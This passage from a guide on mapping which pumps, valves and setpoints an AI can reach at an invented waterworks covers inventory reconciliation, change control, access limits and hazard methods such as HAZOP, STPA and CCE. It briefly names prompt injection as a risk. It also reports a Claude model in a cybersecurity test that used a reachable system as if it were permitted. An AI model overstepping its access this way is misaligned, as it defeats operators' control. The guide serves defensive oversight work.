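- accuracy: whether it matches the engineers' understanding of the system;
- consistency: whether it agrees with other sources, with any conflict investigated;
- date (headed "timelines" in the guidance): when somebody produced it, and whether maintenance since then is likely to have made it wrong.

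The date test takes the least effort. If the pump house wiring diagram is from 2014 and a work order shows that electricians replaced the main pump's starter in 2019, staff can tell that the diagram is suspect without opening a cabinet. The accuracy test can miss a mistake that engineers share. For years, staff at Taum Sauk read the water level from a gauge that had sunk by a foot. NCSC uses "completeness" to describe a document, so a finished and signed drawing of the pump house can pass even if it leaves out the filter's cabinet. The consistency test is the most likely of the four to reveal a missing device, but it works only if another source includes the device.

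Few sites can do all this at once. NCSC would start with the systems whose failure would do most harm to the business or the country. It would then move to third-party connections, especially any that can change settings or control the process, and after those to systems with many links to outside services whose security somebody else configures. An AI that a supplier hosts and that writes setpoints would fall into both of these later groups, so the controllers it can write to belong near the top of the list. NCSC calls its principles goals and concedes that existing sites will need time. Analysts quoted in Riotta's *OT operators urged to map networks or risk major blind spots* cautioned that mapping all of a sprawling, decades-old network may be harder in practice.

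### Comparing three lists at a waterworks

Suppose a larger waterworks has several tanks, a filter hall and a chemical store. The numbers here are invented. Its drawings show 40 actuators, its controller programs include 44, and a walkdown finds 47. After someone matches the lists entry by entry, the combined list has 50 entries, 14 of which need follow-up.

| Where the actuator appears | Entries | What it may mean |
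|---|---|---|
| Drawings, programs and walkdown | 36 | The device exists, and the controller has a variable for it |
| Drawings and programs | 1 | Staff removed it, or it is somewhere the inspectors didn't look |
| Drawings and walkdown | 2 | It starts from another machine's wiring, or a vendor package has its own controller for it |
| Programs and walkdown | 6 | Somebody added it and never updated the drawings |
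| Drawings only | 1 | Nobody built it, or it now has another name |
| Programs only | 1 | The program has a leftover rule for a machine that has gone |
| Walkdown only | 3 | Somebody wired it in locally, or it came inside a vendor package |

The drawings include 38 of the 47 actuators that the inspectors found, or 81%. The programs include 42, or 89%. Together they include 44, so the inventory would have missed three actuators without the walkdown.

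The drawings and the programs disagree about ten entries. Three appear only on the drawings and seven only in the programs. The totals differ by just four, so comparing them would have hidden most of the disagreement.

The six actuators missing only from the drawings are the largest group and probably the least urgent, because anyone who reads the programs will find them. The five that the inspectors found but that aren't in any program are more worrying. A limit in the controller's program can't directly restrict a pump that the program doesn't include, and the pump won't appear in a log of the AI's commands. Until somebody has resolved an entry, it is safest to assume that the actuator exists and that the AI can move it.

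Some of the 50 entries may be duplicates. The valve that appears only on the drawings could be one of the three that only the inspectors found, retagged after a repair. That would leave 49 entries, and the drawings would include 39 of 47 actuators, or 83%. The inspectors may also have missed a device. If the one listed in both the drawings and the programs turns out to be in a chamber under the road, the site has at least 48 actuators. In that case, the drawings include 39 of the 48 and the programs 43, so both percentages rise very slightly.

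The 36 matching entries don't show that the inventory is nearly complete, because the three lists aren't independent. Whoever wrote the controller program probably worked from the drawings, and inspectors tend to carry the drawings with them. A valve outside the fence that the waterworks operates by radio could easily be missing from all three. Wildlife biologists use the overlap between two counts to estimate how many animals they failed to see, but the simplest version of that calculation assumes that an animal missed in one count is no more likely to be missed in the next. That assumption might not hold at a waterworks, because a contractor who left a device off the drawings may well have left it out of the program too, and put its control box behind a panel where an inspector could miss it.

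Confirming that a device exists also doesn't show what can move it. The drain valve could be one of the 36, correctly drawn, programmed and labelled, without anyone having noticed that the AI's account can open it.

### How complete operators' inventories are

Several recent surveys asked operators about their inventories or how much of their OT they can see. *Your security program knows about the firewall* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) report a survey by Honeywell. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one by Palo Alto Networks. *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (IT Brew, 2025) cites the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey by SANS, a security training organisation.

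| Survey | Respondents | Commercial interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell, 2026 | 603 security, risk and operations leaders | Sells industrial controls and OT security | 21% report a complete asset inventory |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | More than 1,600 security and operations leaders | Sells network security | 68% cannot see every connected asset |
| Ponemon, 2025 | 620 IT and cybersecurity practitioners | Carries out research for clients | 42% say their organisation has an asset inventory programme |
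| SANS, 2025 | 330 professionals in industrial sectors | Sells training; the survey had sponsors | 31% have no formal central inventory of remote access points, or no inventory of them at all |

None of these figures counts missing devices or concerns actuators. In Honeywell's survey, a complete inventory meant a full list of what is connected to the organisation's networks, so a company could truthfully claim one without listing any hard-wired valves. The Ponemon result concerns whether a programme exists, and its respondents weren't all from industry.

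Honeywell and Palo Alto Networks sell remedies for the problem they measured, so the way they framed their questions may overstate it. The respondents may understate it, because both companies surveyed leaders, who can be more confident than the staff who work with the equipment. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports a clear example of this gap from the next SANS survey. Every security chief who answered expected the plants to keep running if the company's whole IT network was compromised, with 62% relying on manual control. Among 696 practitioners, only 15% thought their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. The sample of leaders was small and the questions differed. Still, nobody checked the 21% against a walkdown, and the true share could well be lower.

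An organisation's confidence in its security programme is weak evidence that its inventory is complete. In Honeywell's survey, 88% of respondents called their programmes "mature" in gHale's account, or "planned or design-led" in Pogorelec's more modest version, but most of them lacked a complete list. CISO Community's *OT security matures, but visibility lags behind* (2026) reports a survey by Fortinet, another security company, in which more than 700 OT professionals gave their organisations lower maturity ratings than before. Fortinet attributes the drop to respondents becoming more realistic, so a falling score needn't mean that security got worse.

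Old equipment often limits visibility. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 52% named it as a problem, as did 49% of those who said they could see everything. Full threat detection is also less common closer to the machinery. Christopher reports that 20% of respondents had it at Purdue level 3, where site-wide systems such as the historian run, and 10% had it at level 2, where the SCADA screens are. These figures measure detection, not inventory, but a company is less likely to notice a new device on a network it doesn't monitor.

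Companies with better inventories also seem to recover faster. Among Honeywell respondents whose organisations had been through a significant incident, 42% of those with a comprehensive or substantial inventory were running again within six hours, compared with 25% of those with a weaker one. The groups had roughly 350 and 91 respondents, so allowing for sampling error alone, the true gap could be about 7 to 27 percentage points. Pogorelec points out that organisations with good inventories may do many other things well.

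Half of the 2025 SANS respondents had added or greatly expanded asset inventory or network visibility tools in the previous year, but much of what these tools can't record is still in people's heads. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. That is a reason to interview those employees for the actuator inventory this year.

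### Recording changes to the plant

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as the walkdown ends. Suppose it lists about 50 actuators, and staff alter ten of them or their wiring each year. Even if staff record nine of those ten changes, the inventory could have ten wrong entries after ten years.

The usual remedy is change control, in which somebody reviews, approves and documents each modification. NCSC wants the process to define who is responsible, keep earlier versions as an audit trail, and include regular training. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, also treats a complete inventory and robust change management as belonging together (NCCoE, 2026). Its June 2026 draft plan describes a project to demonstrate example systems for managing OT assets and to address difficulties such as old equipment and isolated connections.

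The change form should include the question "What can now move this device that couldn't before?", which an ordinary form may not have. A technician who adds the line that opens the transfer valve above 3.3 metres has installed no equipment and changed no permission, so a form that covers only new hardware would let the change through without an inventory update. The answer should go in the entries for both the valve and the target depth, because the AI has authority over the target.

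Keeping the inventory current is harder in an emergency. If the filter hall is flooding, an electrician will rightly bridge a failed relay first and do the paperwork later. CISA wants the inventory updated even after an emergency change, but this depends on someone remembering the change. A minimum record that takes less than a minute helps: a photograph of the cabinet, a numbered tag on the wire and a line in the shift log. The day staff can then approve the change properly or remove it. A temporary bridge should have an expiry date so that it is reviewed even if the person who fitted it forgets.

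Whoever supervises the AI needs to hear about the bridge the same night, because the AI may still be sending commands to a controller whose outputs now do something different. The AI's account won't show the change.

Regular spot checks show whether change control is working. If five of 50 entries are wrong and an inspector checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 69%. A second random check of ten raises it to about 90%, if nobody has corrected anything in between. To catch devices missing from the list, the inspector should also pick a cabinet or room at random and write down everything in it that can move before looking at the inventory.

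### Changes to the AI

An AI can gain control of more actuators without any change to the plant's valves or wiring. A supplier might add a tool that can run scripts, or an administrator might widen the night shift's permissions, forgetting that the AI logs in under the same role. An update to the supervisory software might start granting write access by controller instead of by value, which would let the AI operate the drain valve. None of these changes would appear on a change form for the plant, so the operator needs to check the inventory after each one. Someone can do this by listing the values that the AI's account can now write and comparing them with the previous list.

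If the operator worked out the AI's reach from permissions and wiring, the inventory still holds after the model is replaced, because a new model with the same account and tools has the same reach. An inventory based on the old model's behaviour may have gaps. If it leaves out the drain valve because the old model never opened it in two years of logs, that entry needs to be restored. The AI in Yokogawa's trial used just two valves in ways that surprised operators, and a different model may find different uses for the equipment.

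The team that changes the plant should also tell the team that runs the AI about the change, even if the inventory entry needs only a new model number. CISA warns that AI models may become less accurate as they meet data unlike their training data, and that changes to a production process can affect their performance. If the waterworks replaces its pump with one that delivers twice as much water, an AI that learned from the old pump may let the tank fill too fast.

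The decision to connect an AI deserves the same scrutiny. Under guidance published by ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, the business case for any new connection to OT should set out what a compromise of the connection could do, which senior person owns the risk, and whether the site would come to rely on outside services and be harder to isolate in an incident. According to the guidance, nobody can assess those impacts and dependencies effectively without a definitive view of the architecture. The operator should therefore finish the inventory before connecting the AI.

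AI may also do some of the record-keeping. In Honeywell's survey, 59% reported using AI for asset inventory and 19% reported that it worked autonomously or as an agent, according to gHale. Software that compares this week's network traffic with last week's could save a lot of labour. But the AI that runs the pumps should not be able to edit the list of what it may move. If it misread a tag and changed the entry to match, the next check against the inventory would not catch the mistake. A person should approve each change, and any AI that proposes changes should have its own account, with no permission to send commands to the plant.

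### Who may read the inventory

A good actuator inventory would save an intruder months of work. NCSC calls the definitive record a high-value target and says the information stays useful for as long as OT equipment remains in service, which is often a long time. The danger grows as the operator combines sources. A pump's model number, the limits on a setpoint and the route to a controller may be fairly harmless separately, but together they could show someone how to cause damage. CISA makes a similar point about the operating data that companies centralise for AI.

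Pogorelec reports that by early August 2026, attackers had hit water systems in at least seven US states, and some operators had lost monitoring or control of their equipment.

NCSC advises giving access to the record only to people who need it for their work, with stronger login checks for the most valuable parts. If the OT network can't protect the record adequately, the office network may be a better place for it. Restricting who can change the record matters as much as restricting who can read it, since an engineer who trusts an altered drawing might misconfigure a controller. NCSC suggests using version control and digital signatures to guard against such changes. Backups should survive ransomware.

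Too much secrecy keeps information from people who need it. An electrician called out at night needs to know that the dosing pump starts with the main pump, and may need to know it when the network is down. The waterworks could keep a printed sheet for each cabinet in a locked box on site, listing only the equipment that the cabinet drives. The full record, with its routes, accounts and unresolved gaps, would stay elsewhere.

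Whether the AI should see the inventory is harder to decide. A good reason to allow it is that the AI could then keep the target below 3.3 metres, the level above which the transfer valve opens, or tell an operator before going higher. Without the inventory, the AI will open the valve by accident, and it could learn the connection only after moving the valve a few times.

However, anyone who takes over the AI's account can read whatever the AI can read. An intruder might not need the password, because hidden instructions in ordinary-looking text can mislead an AI. CISA lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of using AI in OT. The AI could also misuse the information without any intruder. If the inventory records an open route to the drain valve but doesn't plainly state that the AI may not use it, the AI could repeat the mistake of a Claude model in one of Anthropic's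 cybersecurity tests, which treated a system it could reach as one it was permitted to use.

A compromise based on least privilege is to give the AI the entries for the actuators it has permission to use, along with the known side effects of moving them. It doesn't need the routes to other controllers, the account details or the list of the 14 unresolved entries. If knowing about a forbidden actuator would help the AI avoid moving it, the operator can give the AI a rule instead, such as "keep the target below 3.3 metres", which reveals much less than the wiring. Withholding the rest is only a precaution. An AI with network access may find the drain valve anyway, so its account must still be unable to open the valve.

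### What the rules ask for

The CISA and NCSC guidance is not binding, but many operators are also subject to binding rules. In the 2025 SANS survey, 58% of respondents had at least one facility subject to mandatory cybersecurity rules, and 26% of those reported a possible violation that an audit or the organisation itself had found.

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. NCSC refers readers to different parts of it for different jobs:

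- part 2-1 for running an asset discovery programme and protecting data about the control system;
- part 3-2 for assessing risk and for dividing a network into zones, with defined conduits between them;
- part 2-4 for the security duties of service providers;
- part 4-1 for the way manufacturers develop secure products.

Part 2-1 is the natural place to start an actuator inventory, and part 2-4 is relevant to suppliers who can log in to a pump.

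Operators on the North American power grid have to check the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP). In the European Union, the obvious texts to check are the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the national law that implements it, and the AI Act. What all these texts require of a site depends on its sector, its size and the version in force. Someone who can compare the current text with the site's equipment should find out whether a rule covers only programmable devices or also the machinery they drive, how soon after a change the record must be correct, and whether emergency work gets extra time. If a rule covers only programmable devices, a list that ends at the PLC could satisfy it while omitting thirty valves that the PLC controls.

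Passing an audit is weak evidence that an actuator inventory is complete. Among Honeywell's respondents, 74% of organisations that had passed every audit reported a significant incident, against 73% of those with failures or findings. Christopher found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and risks to physical safety. That comparison is based on small numbers, because only 22% of Christopher's 330 respondents had an incident, and 8% of those incidents, or about six, put physical safety or reliability at risk.

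A rule could also require a list of the physical effects each actuator can have on the water, the machinery or the people nearby. NCSC's guidance comes close to this. It tells owners to record how critical each asset is, partly by asking whether its failure would harm people, equipment or the environment. But an actuator can also do harm while working perfectly. If the transfer valve fails shut, the neighbouring tank may only fill more slowly, but if the valve opens on command when that tank is already full, the tank overflows. An inventory entry that covers only failure would leave out the overflow.

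NCSC also lists hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs), in which engineers work through what could go wrong in a process, among the information an organisation may hold. These studies are a better place to look for physical effects than any asset list, but they may not consider what happens when software sends a wrong command. In the 2025 SANS survey, only 23% of respondents said their organisations' resilience planning brought control-system cyber risks into HAZOPs or similar safety assessments.

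## Working out what the reachable actuators can do to the process

An operator can list every valve, pump and breaker correctly and still not know what harm they can do. Circuit breakers connect and disconnect generators every day without damage, but in the Aurora test of 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States destroyed a generator by operating breakers at the wrong moments. CNN reported on the test that year and obtained a video in which the generator shakes and smokes. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *PLCBench* that, by contrast, a controller may accept a command that is irrelevant to the process, that its own program then overwrites, or that has no lasting physical effect.

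### One setpoint, by day and by night

The waterworks' AI may set the main tank's target depth anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, and the transfer valve opens when the depth rises above 3.3 metres. Suppose the valve lets 80 cubic metres an hour flow into a lower tank of the same size. Both tanks are at 3 metres, nobody draws from the lower tank at night, and the AI sets the main tank's target to 3.5 metres.

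At night, customers take 10 cubic metres an hour from the main tank and the pump adds 100. The water in the main tank reaches 3.3 metres after ten minutes and the valve opens. The lower tank has room for 50 cubic metres, so it overflows about 37 minutes later. The main tank is then at 3.4 metres, well below the float switch at 3.8. When the main tank reaches 3.5, the controller holds it there, which keeps the valve open and the lower tank overflowing.

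During the day, customers take 60 cubic metres an hour. With the valve open, the main tank loses 140 cubic metres an hour and receives 100, so its level soon drops below 3.3 and the valve closes. The valve keeps opening and closing, sending the lower tank an average of 40 cubic metres an hour, which the lower tank's own customers may well use.

Nothing broke in either case, and the AI stayed within its permission. Removing the line that opens the valve would protect the lower tank but could endanger the main one. If the pump fails to stop at night while the float switch is out of order, the main tank overflows in 33 minutes without the valve and in about 3 hours 40 minutes with it. The technician's undocumented change may have been a deliberate safeguard.

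### Too many combinations to check

A site with 20 on/off actuators has

$$\binom{20}{2} = \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

pairs of actuators and

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible joint states. At a minute each, someone could consider every pair in just over three hours, but all the joint states would take two years without a break. Even that would leave out the order of the commands, how long each lasts and how full the tanks are.

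Checking only pairs of actuators could miss the overflow at the lower tank, because running the pump and the transfer valve together is harmless for most of the day. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that engineers can study a system piece by piece only if the parts work independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be examined two at a time. The two tanks don't meet these conditions because the water level links the pump to the valve.

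Engineers therefore need a way to find the dangerous combinations without checking every combination. Three published methods do this. One starts from departures from normal operation, another from commands, and the third from the worst outcomes.

### Hazard and operability studies

Chemical engineers have used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) since the 1960s, and it has an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team from operations, engineering and safety works through the plant's drawings, operating limits and intended behaviour. Marszal (2016), in *Security process hazard analysis review*, and a teaching page from the University of Idaho describe much the same procedure:

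1. Divide the plant into nodes, which are sections with similar operating conditions. The main tank and its pump could be one.
2. State what the node is meant to do, such as hold the water between 2.5 and 3.5 metres.
3. Combine a quantity, such as flow or level, with a guide word, such as "more" or "reverse", to describe a deviation.
4. List the possible causes and consequences of that deviation.
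5. List the existing protections, decide whether they are adequate and recommend any changes.
6. Repeat for the other guide words, quantities and nodes.

The result is a worksheet. Part of it for the tank might look like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Level above 3.5 metres | The pump doesn't stop | The main tank overflows | Float switch |
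| Less | Level below 2.5 metres | The AI sets a low target before a hot afternoon | The town runs short of water | Low-level alarm |
| Reverse | Water runs back into the well | The pump stops | The tank drains | Check valve, which lets water through one way only |
| As well as | Water fills the lower tank as well as the main one | The depth passes 3.3 metres | The lower tank overflows | None |

According to the consultancy Primatech, "as well as" means that the plant does everything intended and something else too, so it suits the transfer valve. The team can fill in that row only if somebody knows about the valve. A team working from a drawing that shows a handwheel will probably conclude that the valve stays shut, so the actuator inventory should come before the HAZOP.

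A process hazard study takes a team of at least five people between one and eight weeks, depending on the size of the plant. Many sites already have one, and starting from it avoids that work. However, Cormier and Ng (2018) note in *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis* that these studies generally consider unintentional causes, such as human error or equipment failure. Someone who reads "the pump doesn't stop" as a stuck switch may not consider software that deliberately keeps the pump running.

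Marszal's security review fills part of that gap by reusing the worksheet. The analyst keeps a row only if someone in control of the site's computers could both produce its cause and defeat every protection. This test works just as well for an AI, whether malicious or mistaken, and the inventory can narrow it to the equipment the AI can reach.

At the waterworks, the team removes the main tank's overflow from the list because the float switch has its own relay. The lower tank's overflow stays on the list because the AI can cause it and nothing prevents it. For each remaining item, the team either chooses one of four levels of computer security based on how bad the consequence would be, or adds a protection that doesn't depend on software.

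In Marszal's example, a chemical reactor could overheat and burst. Two alarms and an automatic shutdown protect it. The alarms rely on operators responding, and all three protections depend on computers. If the accident might kill one person, the team chooses level 2, which the plant can meet. The level rises to 4 if several people outside the fence might die, and few plants could reach that without difficult and expensive changes. Instead of making those changes, the team adds a second temperature sensor and a simple relay that closes a valve without any software.

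Marszal's company, Kenexis, sells this kind of work, and the article offers a worked example but no trial. Anything the original HAZOP left out will also be missing from the review. The analyst drops a row from the list as soon as they find one protection that software can't defeat, even if that protection doesn't work. For example, a float switch mounted too high, like the probes at Taum Sauk, would still remove the overflow from the list.

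*Process hazard and operability analysis of BPCS and SIS malicious manipulations* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and Cozzani, 2023) presents POROS 2.0, a method that reverses the direction of HAZOP. It starts from an unwanted event, such as a spill, and works back to the physical mechanisms that could cause it, then to the sets of equipment changes that could produce each mechanism. This works well for combinations of changes, because the team considers only those that lead to the event. Someone who starts from "the lower tank overflows" has to ask where the water comes from, and soon reaches the transfer valve. Earlier versions were cumbersome on complex plants and sometimes missed effects that spread beyond the section where they began. Version 2.0 traces effects from one section to the next and lets the team drop minor or far-fetched scenarios to save time. The paper demonstrates the method on an offshore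 gas platform.

### System-theoretic process analysis

In Washington state, a car ferry service once came to a standstill because rental cars wouldn't start when they arrived in port. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferry had moved the cars. Leveson and Thomas use this case to show that a system can go wrong when every part does what its designers wanted. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, looks for such cases by treating safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

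1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss, such as "a tank overflows". Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what can give each command and what information comes back. At the waterworks, the AI sends a target to the supervisory system, which passes it to the controller, which runs the pump.
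3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Work out the scenarios.** The team asks why a controller might give the unsafe command, and why the plant might not carry out a safe one.

The diagram from step 2 may be enough to reveal a problem. If the AI receives the main tank's depth but not the lower tank's, it can't detect when a high target is dangerous.

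Step 3 uses four kinds of unsafe control action. The fourth applies only to commands that continue for some time, so the example for it is the controller's command to run the pump.

| Kind | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command leads to a hazard | The AI doesn't raise the target before a hot afternoon, and the town runs short of water |
| Giving a command leads to a hazard | The AI sets the target to 3.5 metres at night when the lower tank is nearly full |
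| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI lowers the target an hour after the lower tank has filled |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The controller keeps running the pump after the main tank is full |

The most important part of each entry is when the command is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe, so the entry has to state the circumstances. For example, "The AI sets the target to 3.5 metres" becomes a finding only when someone adds "at night when the lower tank is nearly full".

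The team then turns each finding into a rule. With room for $V$ cubic metres in the lower tank and a flow of $q$ through the valve, the longest the AI can safely hold the main tank above 3.3 metres is

$$t = \frac{V}{q} = \frac{50}{80}\ \text{hours} \approx 37\ \text{minutes}.$$

That assumes nobody is drawing from the lower tank. A rule based on the lower tank's measured depth would be safer than one based on a clock.

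A team can start STPA with one controller, one command and one process, and add detail later. The analysis produces a list of unsafe commands, the scenarios that could lead to them and the rules that would prevent them. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found everything that older methods found and much more, at far lower cost. Both advocate the method, and other evidence is more mixed.

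*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares STPA and HAZOP on the same design, in which self-driving carriers would move containers around a port on roads shared with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The methods took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, including commands that arrived late or in the wrong order.

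The methods differed in what they tend to overlook. HAZOP treats a system that works as intended as safe, so it doesn't help a team find flaws in the intention itself. STPA does, and it also covers whether a controller gets feedback that its command was carried out. HAZOP lets the team choose its own guide words, which could in theory help with autonomous machines, although the researchers found no useful new ones. The study had only two or three people on each side and didn't count the scenarios, so it can't show that one method is better, but it is evidence against the claim that STPA takes far fewer resources.

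STPA can still be worth doing after other methods. In a presentation on subsea equipment, Kim cites Pereira and colleagues (2006) on the US missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analysis. Two people spent three months on STPA and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, also reports that STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed in some systems.

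Automated vehicles are the closest of these applications to an infrastructure AI. They include the port carriers and a car's collision-avoidance system, for which Abbas, Wnuk and Höst found STPA effective. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* describes how two independent teams applied different methods to a design for an autonomous ship, and proposes combining the methods for more complete results.

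These systems have to make decisions without a person, as an AI at the waterworks would, but they don't show how well STPA handles an AI that learned from data. Step 3 should work much as usual, because a target of 3.5 metres has the same effect on the water whatever chose it. Step 4 is harder because the team has to work out what the controller assumes about the plant. An engineer can read those assumptions in an ordinary controller's program, but not easily in a neural network. The team may have to assume that the AI could give any command its account allows, for no reason they can identify.

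### Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven method

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a method from Idaho National Laboratory, where the Aurora test took place, starts from the outcomes that would harm an organisation most. Teams using it assume that an intruder already has every password and understands the plant. This assumption is also useful for an AI because it stops the team from dismissing an outcome on the grounds that the AI would never want it or wouldn't have permission.

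Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, set out the four phases. In the first, the team lists events that would badly disrupt the organisation's main service and that someone could cause through its computers. It gives each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria. The example weights, which electricity experts chose, produce the score

$$100 \times \frac{3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + C}{70}.$$

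Here $A$ is the area affected, $D$ the duration, $B$ how widely the affected technology is used, $I$ the loss of confidence in the system afterwards, $S$ the danger to people and $C$ the cost.

The worked example is an accident at a new power station. A power interruption disabled the control system, and the pumps that should have kept oil flowing to a steam turbine didn't start. The turbine lost all its oil as it slowed down. Repairs cost $12 million, and the owner lost $30 million in income. The accident scores 38 of 70 possible points, or 54%.

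These weights could mislead an operator who cares most about safety. An accident that kills someone but causes no outage or other loss would get 10 points, or 14%. Each organisation can change the weights, but the same accident would reach only 20% even with the highest suggested weight for safety. It would be sensible to keep any event that could kill someone on the list, whatever its score.

The other three phases would go like this at the waterworks, for an overflow that floods a road below the lower tank:

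- **Phase 2** collects everything about the systems involved, including suppliers and maintenance. A good actuator inventory would supply much of this.
- **Phase 3** works out what access, information and actions someone would need to cause the flood. The operator can then compare those actions with the AI's reach.
- **Phase 4** looks for an engineering change that makes the event impossible to cause by computer alone. If there isn't a practical one, the team looks for ways to detect the problem, respond to it and recover.

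The laboratory's example for phase 4 is very similar to the main tank. In the example, a separate float switch disconnects the pump from its power supply.

CCE covers identical equipment across many sites, which a study of one site can miss. An AI that runs the same model of controller at 30 pumping stations could make the same mistake at all of them in one night. Each failure might be minor by itself, but together they could leave a region without water and with more repairs than its crews could handle.

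Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), a fact sheet for organisations whose services are critical to national security, estimates that the method takes 9 to 12 months and a team of 6 to 12 staff, whose combined time equals one or two full-time jobs. That is 9 to 24 months of one person's work. A small waterworks couldn't spare that much staff time, but it could spend an afternoon on the first phase by asking which three events would be worst.

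Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, reports more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence sites. The first trial, with Florida Power and Light, changed how the company ran its digital systems. For a gas company, the team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. The laboratory published these results about its own method, without a comparison group. They suggest that the method helps a large company decide where to look first, but they don't show how often the method misses something serious.

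### What interlocks and safety systems prevent

Whichever method the team uses, it has to decide how far to trust the existing protections. Each one prevents a particular outcome and depends on particular equipment:

| Protection | What it prevents | What it shares with the equipment it guards |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the SCADA screen at 3.6 metres | The main tank overflowing, if someone responds | Depth sensor, controller and network |
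| Interlock in the controller's program that stops the pump when the well is low | The pump running dry | Controller and its power supply |
| Float switch at 3.8 metres with its own relay | The main tank overflowing | Possibly a power supply |

None of these protects the lower tank. The alarm may not leave enough time either, because at night, with the transfer valve shut, the water rises from 3.6 metres to the rim in 13 minutes.

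The interlock depends on the controller that runs it. An AI that can change the controller's program could start the pump and remove the interlock in the same edit, and a controller crash could disable both the pump control and the interlock. Separate controllers may not be independent either. The duplicate pump controllers at Browns Ferry, for example, shared a network.

Power supplies are easier to forget because they don't appear on a network diagram. At the power station with the damaged turbine, the power interruption that disabled the control system also kept the oil pumps from starting. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar design in an aircraft whose lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned in 2013. Valves were supposed to direct smoke out of the plane if a battery failed, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them. Checking each valve by itself would not have revealed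 this dependency.

A shared power supply is dangerous when the equipment can keep running without the protection. A turbine, for example, keeps spinning after a power cut and still needs oil. If the waterworks' pump and float switch lose power together, the pump stops, which is what the switch was for. But the pump could have a backup generator that doesn't supply the float switch's relay. When the generator takes over, the pump stays off if the relay needs power to let it run, but the switch won't work if the relay needs power to stop the pump.

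Engineers can check this during a planned shutdown by switching off each power supply and network connection in turn and noting which protections stop working. ISA, the International Society of Automation, notes that the safety standard IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment for automatic safety systems. That assessment is a good time to check whether the AI's account can send anything to the safety system, including a new alarm limit or a maintenance bypass command.

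The inventory can then list outcomes as well as equipment. The entry for the main tank's target depth might read: "If the target is set above 3.3 metres at night with the lower tank at 3 metres, the lower tank overflows about 48 minutes after the change. There is no automatic protection." The 48 minutes include the time the main tank takes to reach 3.3 metres.

### Whether these methods depend on imagination

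A common objection is that a hazard study can find only what its participants think of. The University of Idaho's page largely supports this by describing HAZOP as a way to stimulate the participants' imagination. Primatech warns that a team working mechanically through a standard list of deviations is likely to miss important ones. STPA and CCE also rely on people to suggest the circumstances and the worst events.

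*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazard lists of two companies competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a vehicle. Each company had an experienced team, and the two teams spent similar hours using HAZOP, checklists and past experience. Halfway through, they had found 56 hazards between them, but only 22 were on both lists. One team had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed poor ventilation.

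The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards existed, just as it does in wildlife counts. If the teams found $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards and had $N_{12}$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}} = \frac{45 \times 33}{22} \approx 68,$$

so both teams had probably missed about 12. By the end, they shared 35 of 46 hazards, and the estimate suggested that only about one was missing from both lists. That may be too optimistic, because teams with similar training tend to miss the same things. Some of the disagreement was also legitimate, since the companies had designed different equipment.

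The teams agreed less about how bad the accidents would be. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two others, one team answered "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the large gaps came from differences between the designs; one used more toxic materials, for example. An operator should be wary of a consequence score from a single team.

Caseley and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Suokas, in which HAZOP found 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. That is a strong result for a few weeks of meetings, but HAZOP still missed 29% of those hazards, so it would be a poor basis for telling an AI that anything HAZOP did not identify as a hazard is safe.

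One reply is that structure helps imagination. Few people would think of the lower tank on their own, but the prompt "as well as" encourages them to ask where else the water could go. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) goes further and sets out a formal procedure for STPA's last step, which depends most on the analyst's ideas. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook and is assessing his own procedure, reports that it is more rigorous and repeatable and often catches flaws that nobody knew about. It also has more steps and rules, so it takes longer to teach.

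Another approach is to use more than one team or method. The Ministry of Defence told the winning company about some of the hazards it had apparently missed. At a waterworks, two small groups could study the same tank separately, one with HAZOP and the other with STPA, and then compare lists. It helps if one group includes a night-shift operator and the other an electrician, since two groups of engineers might share blind spots.

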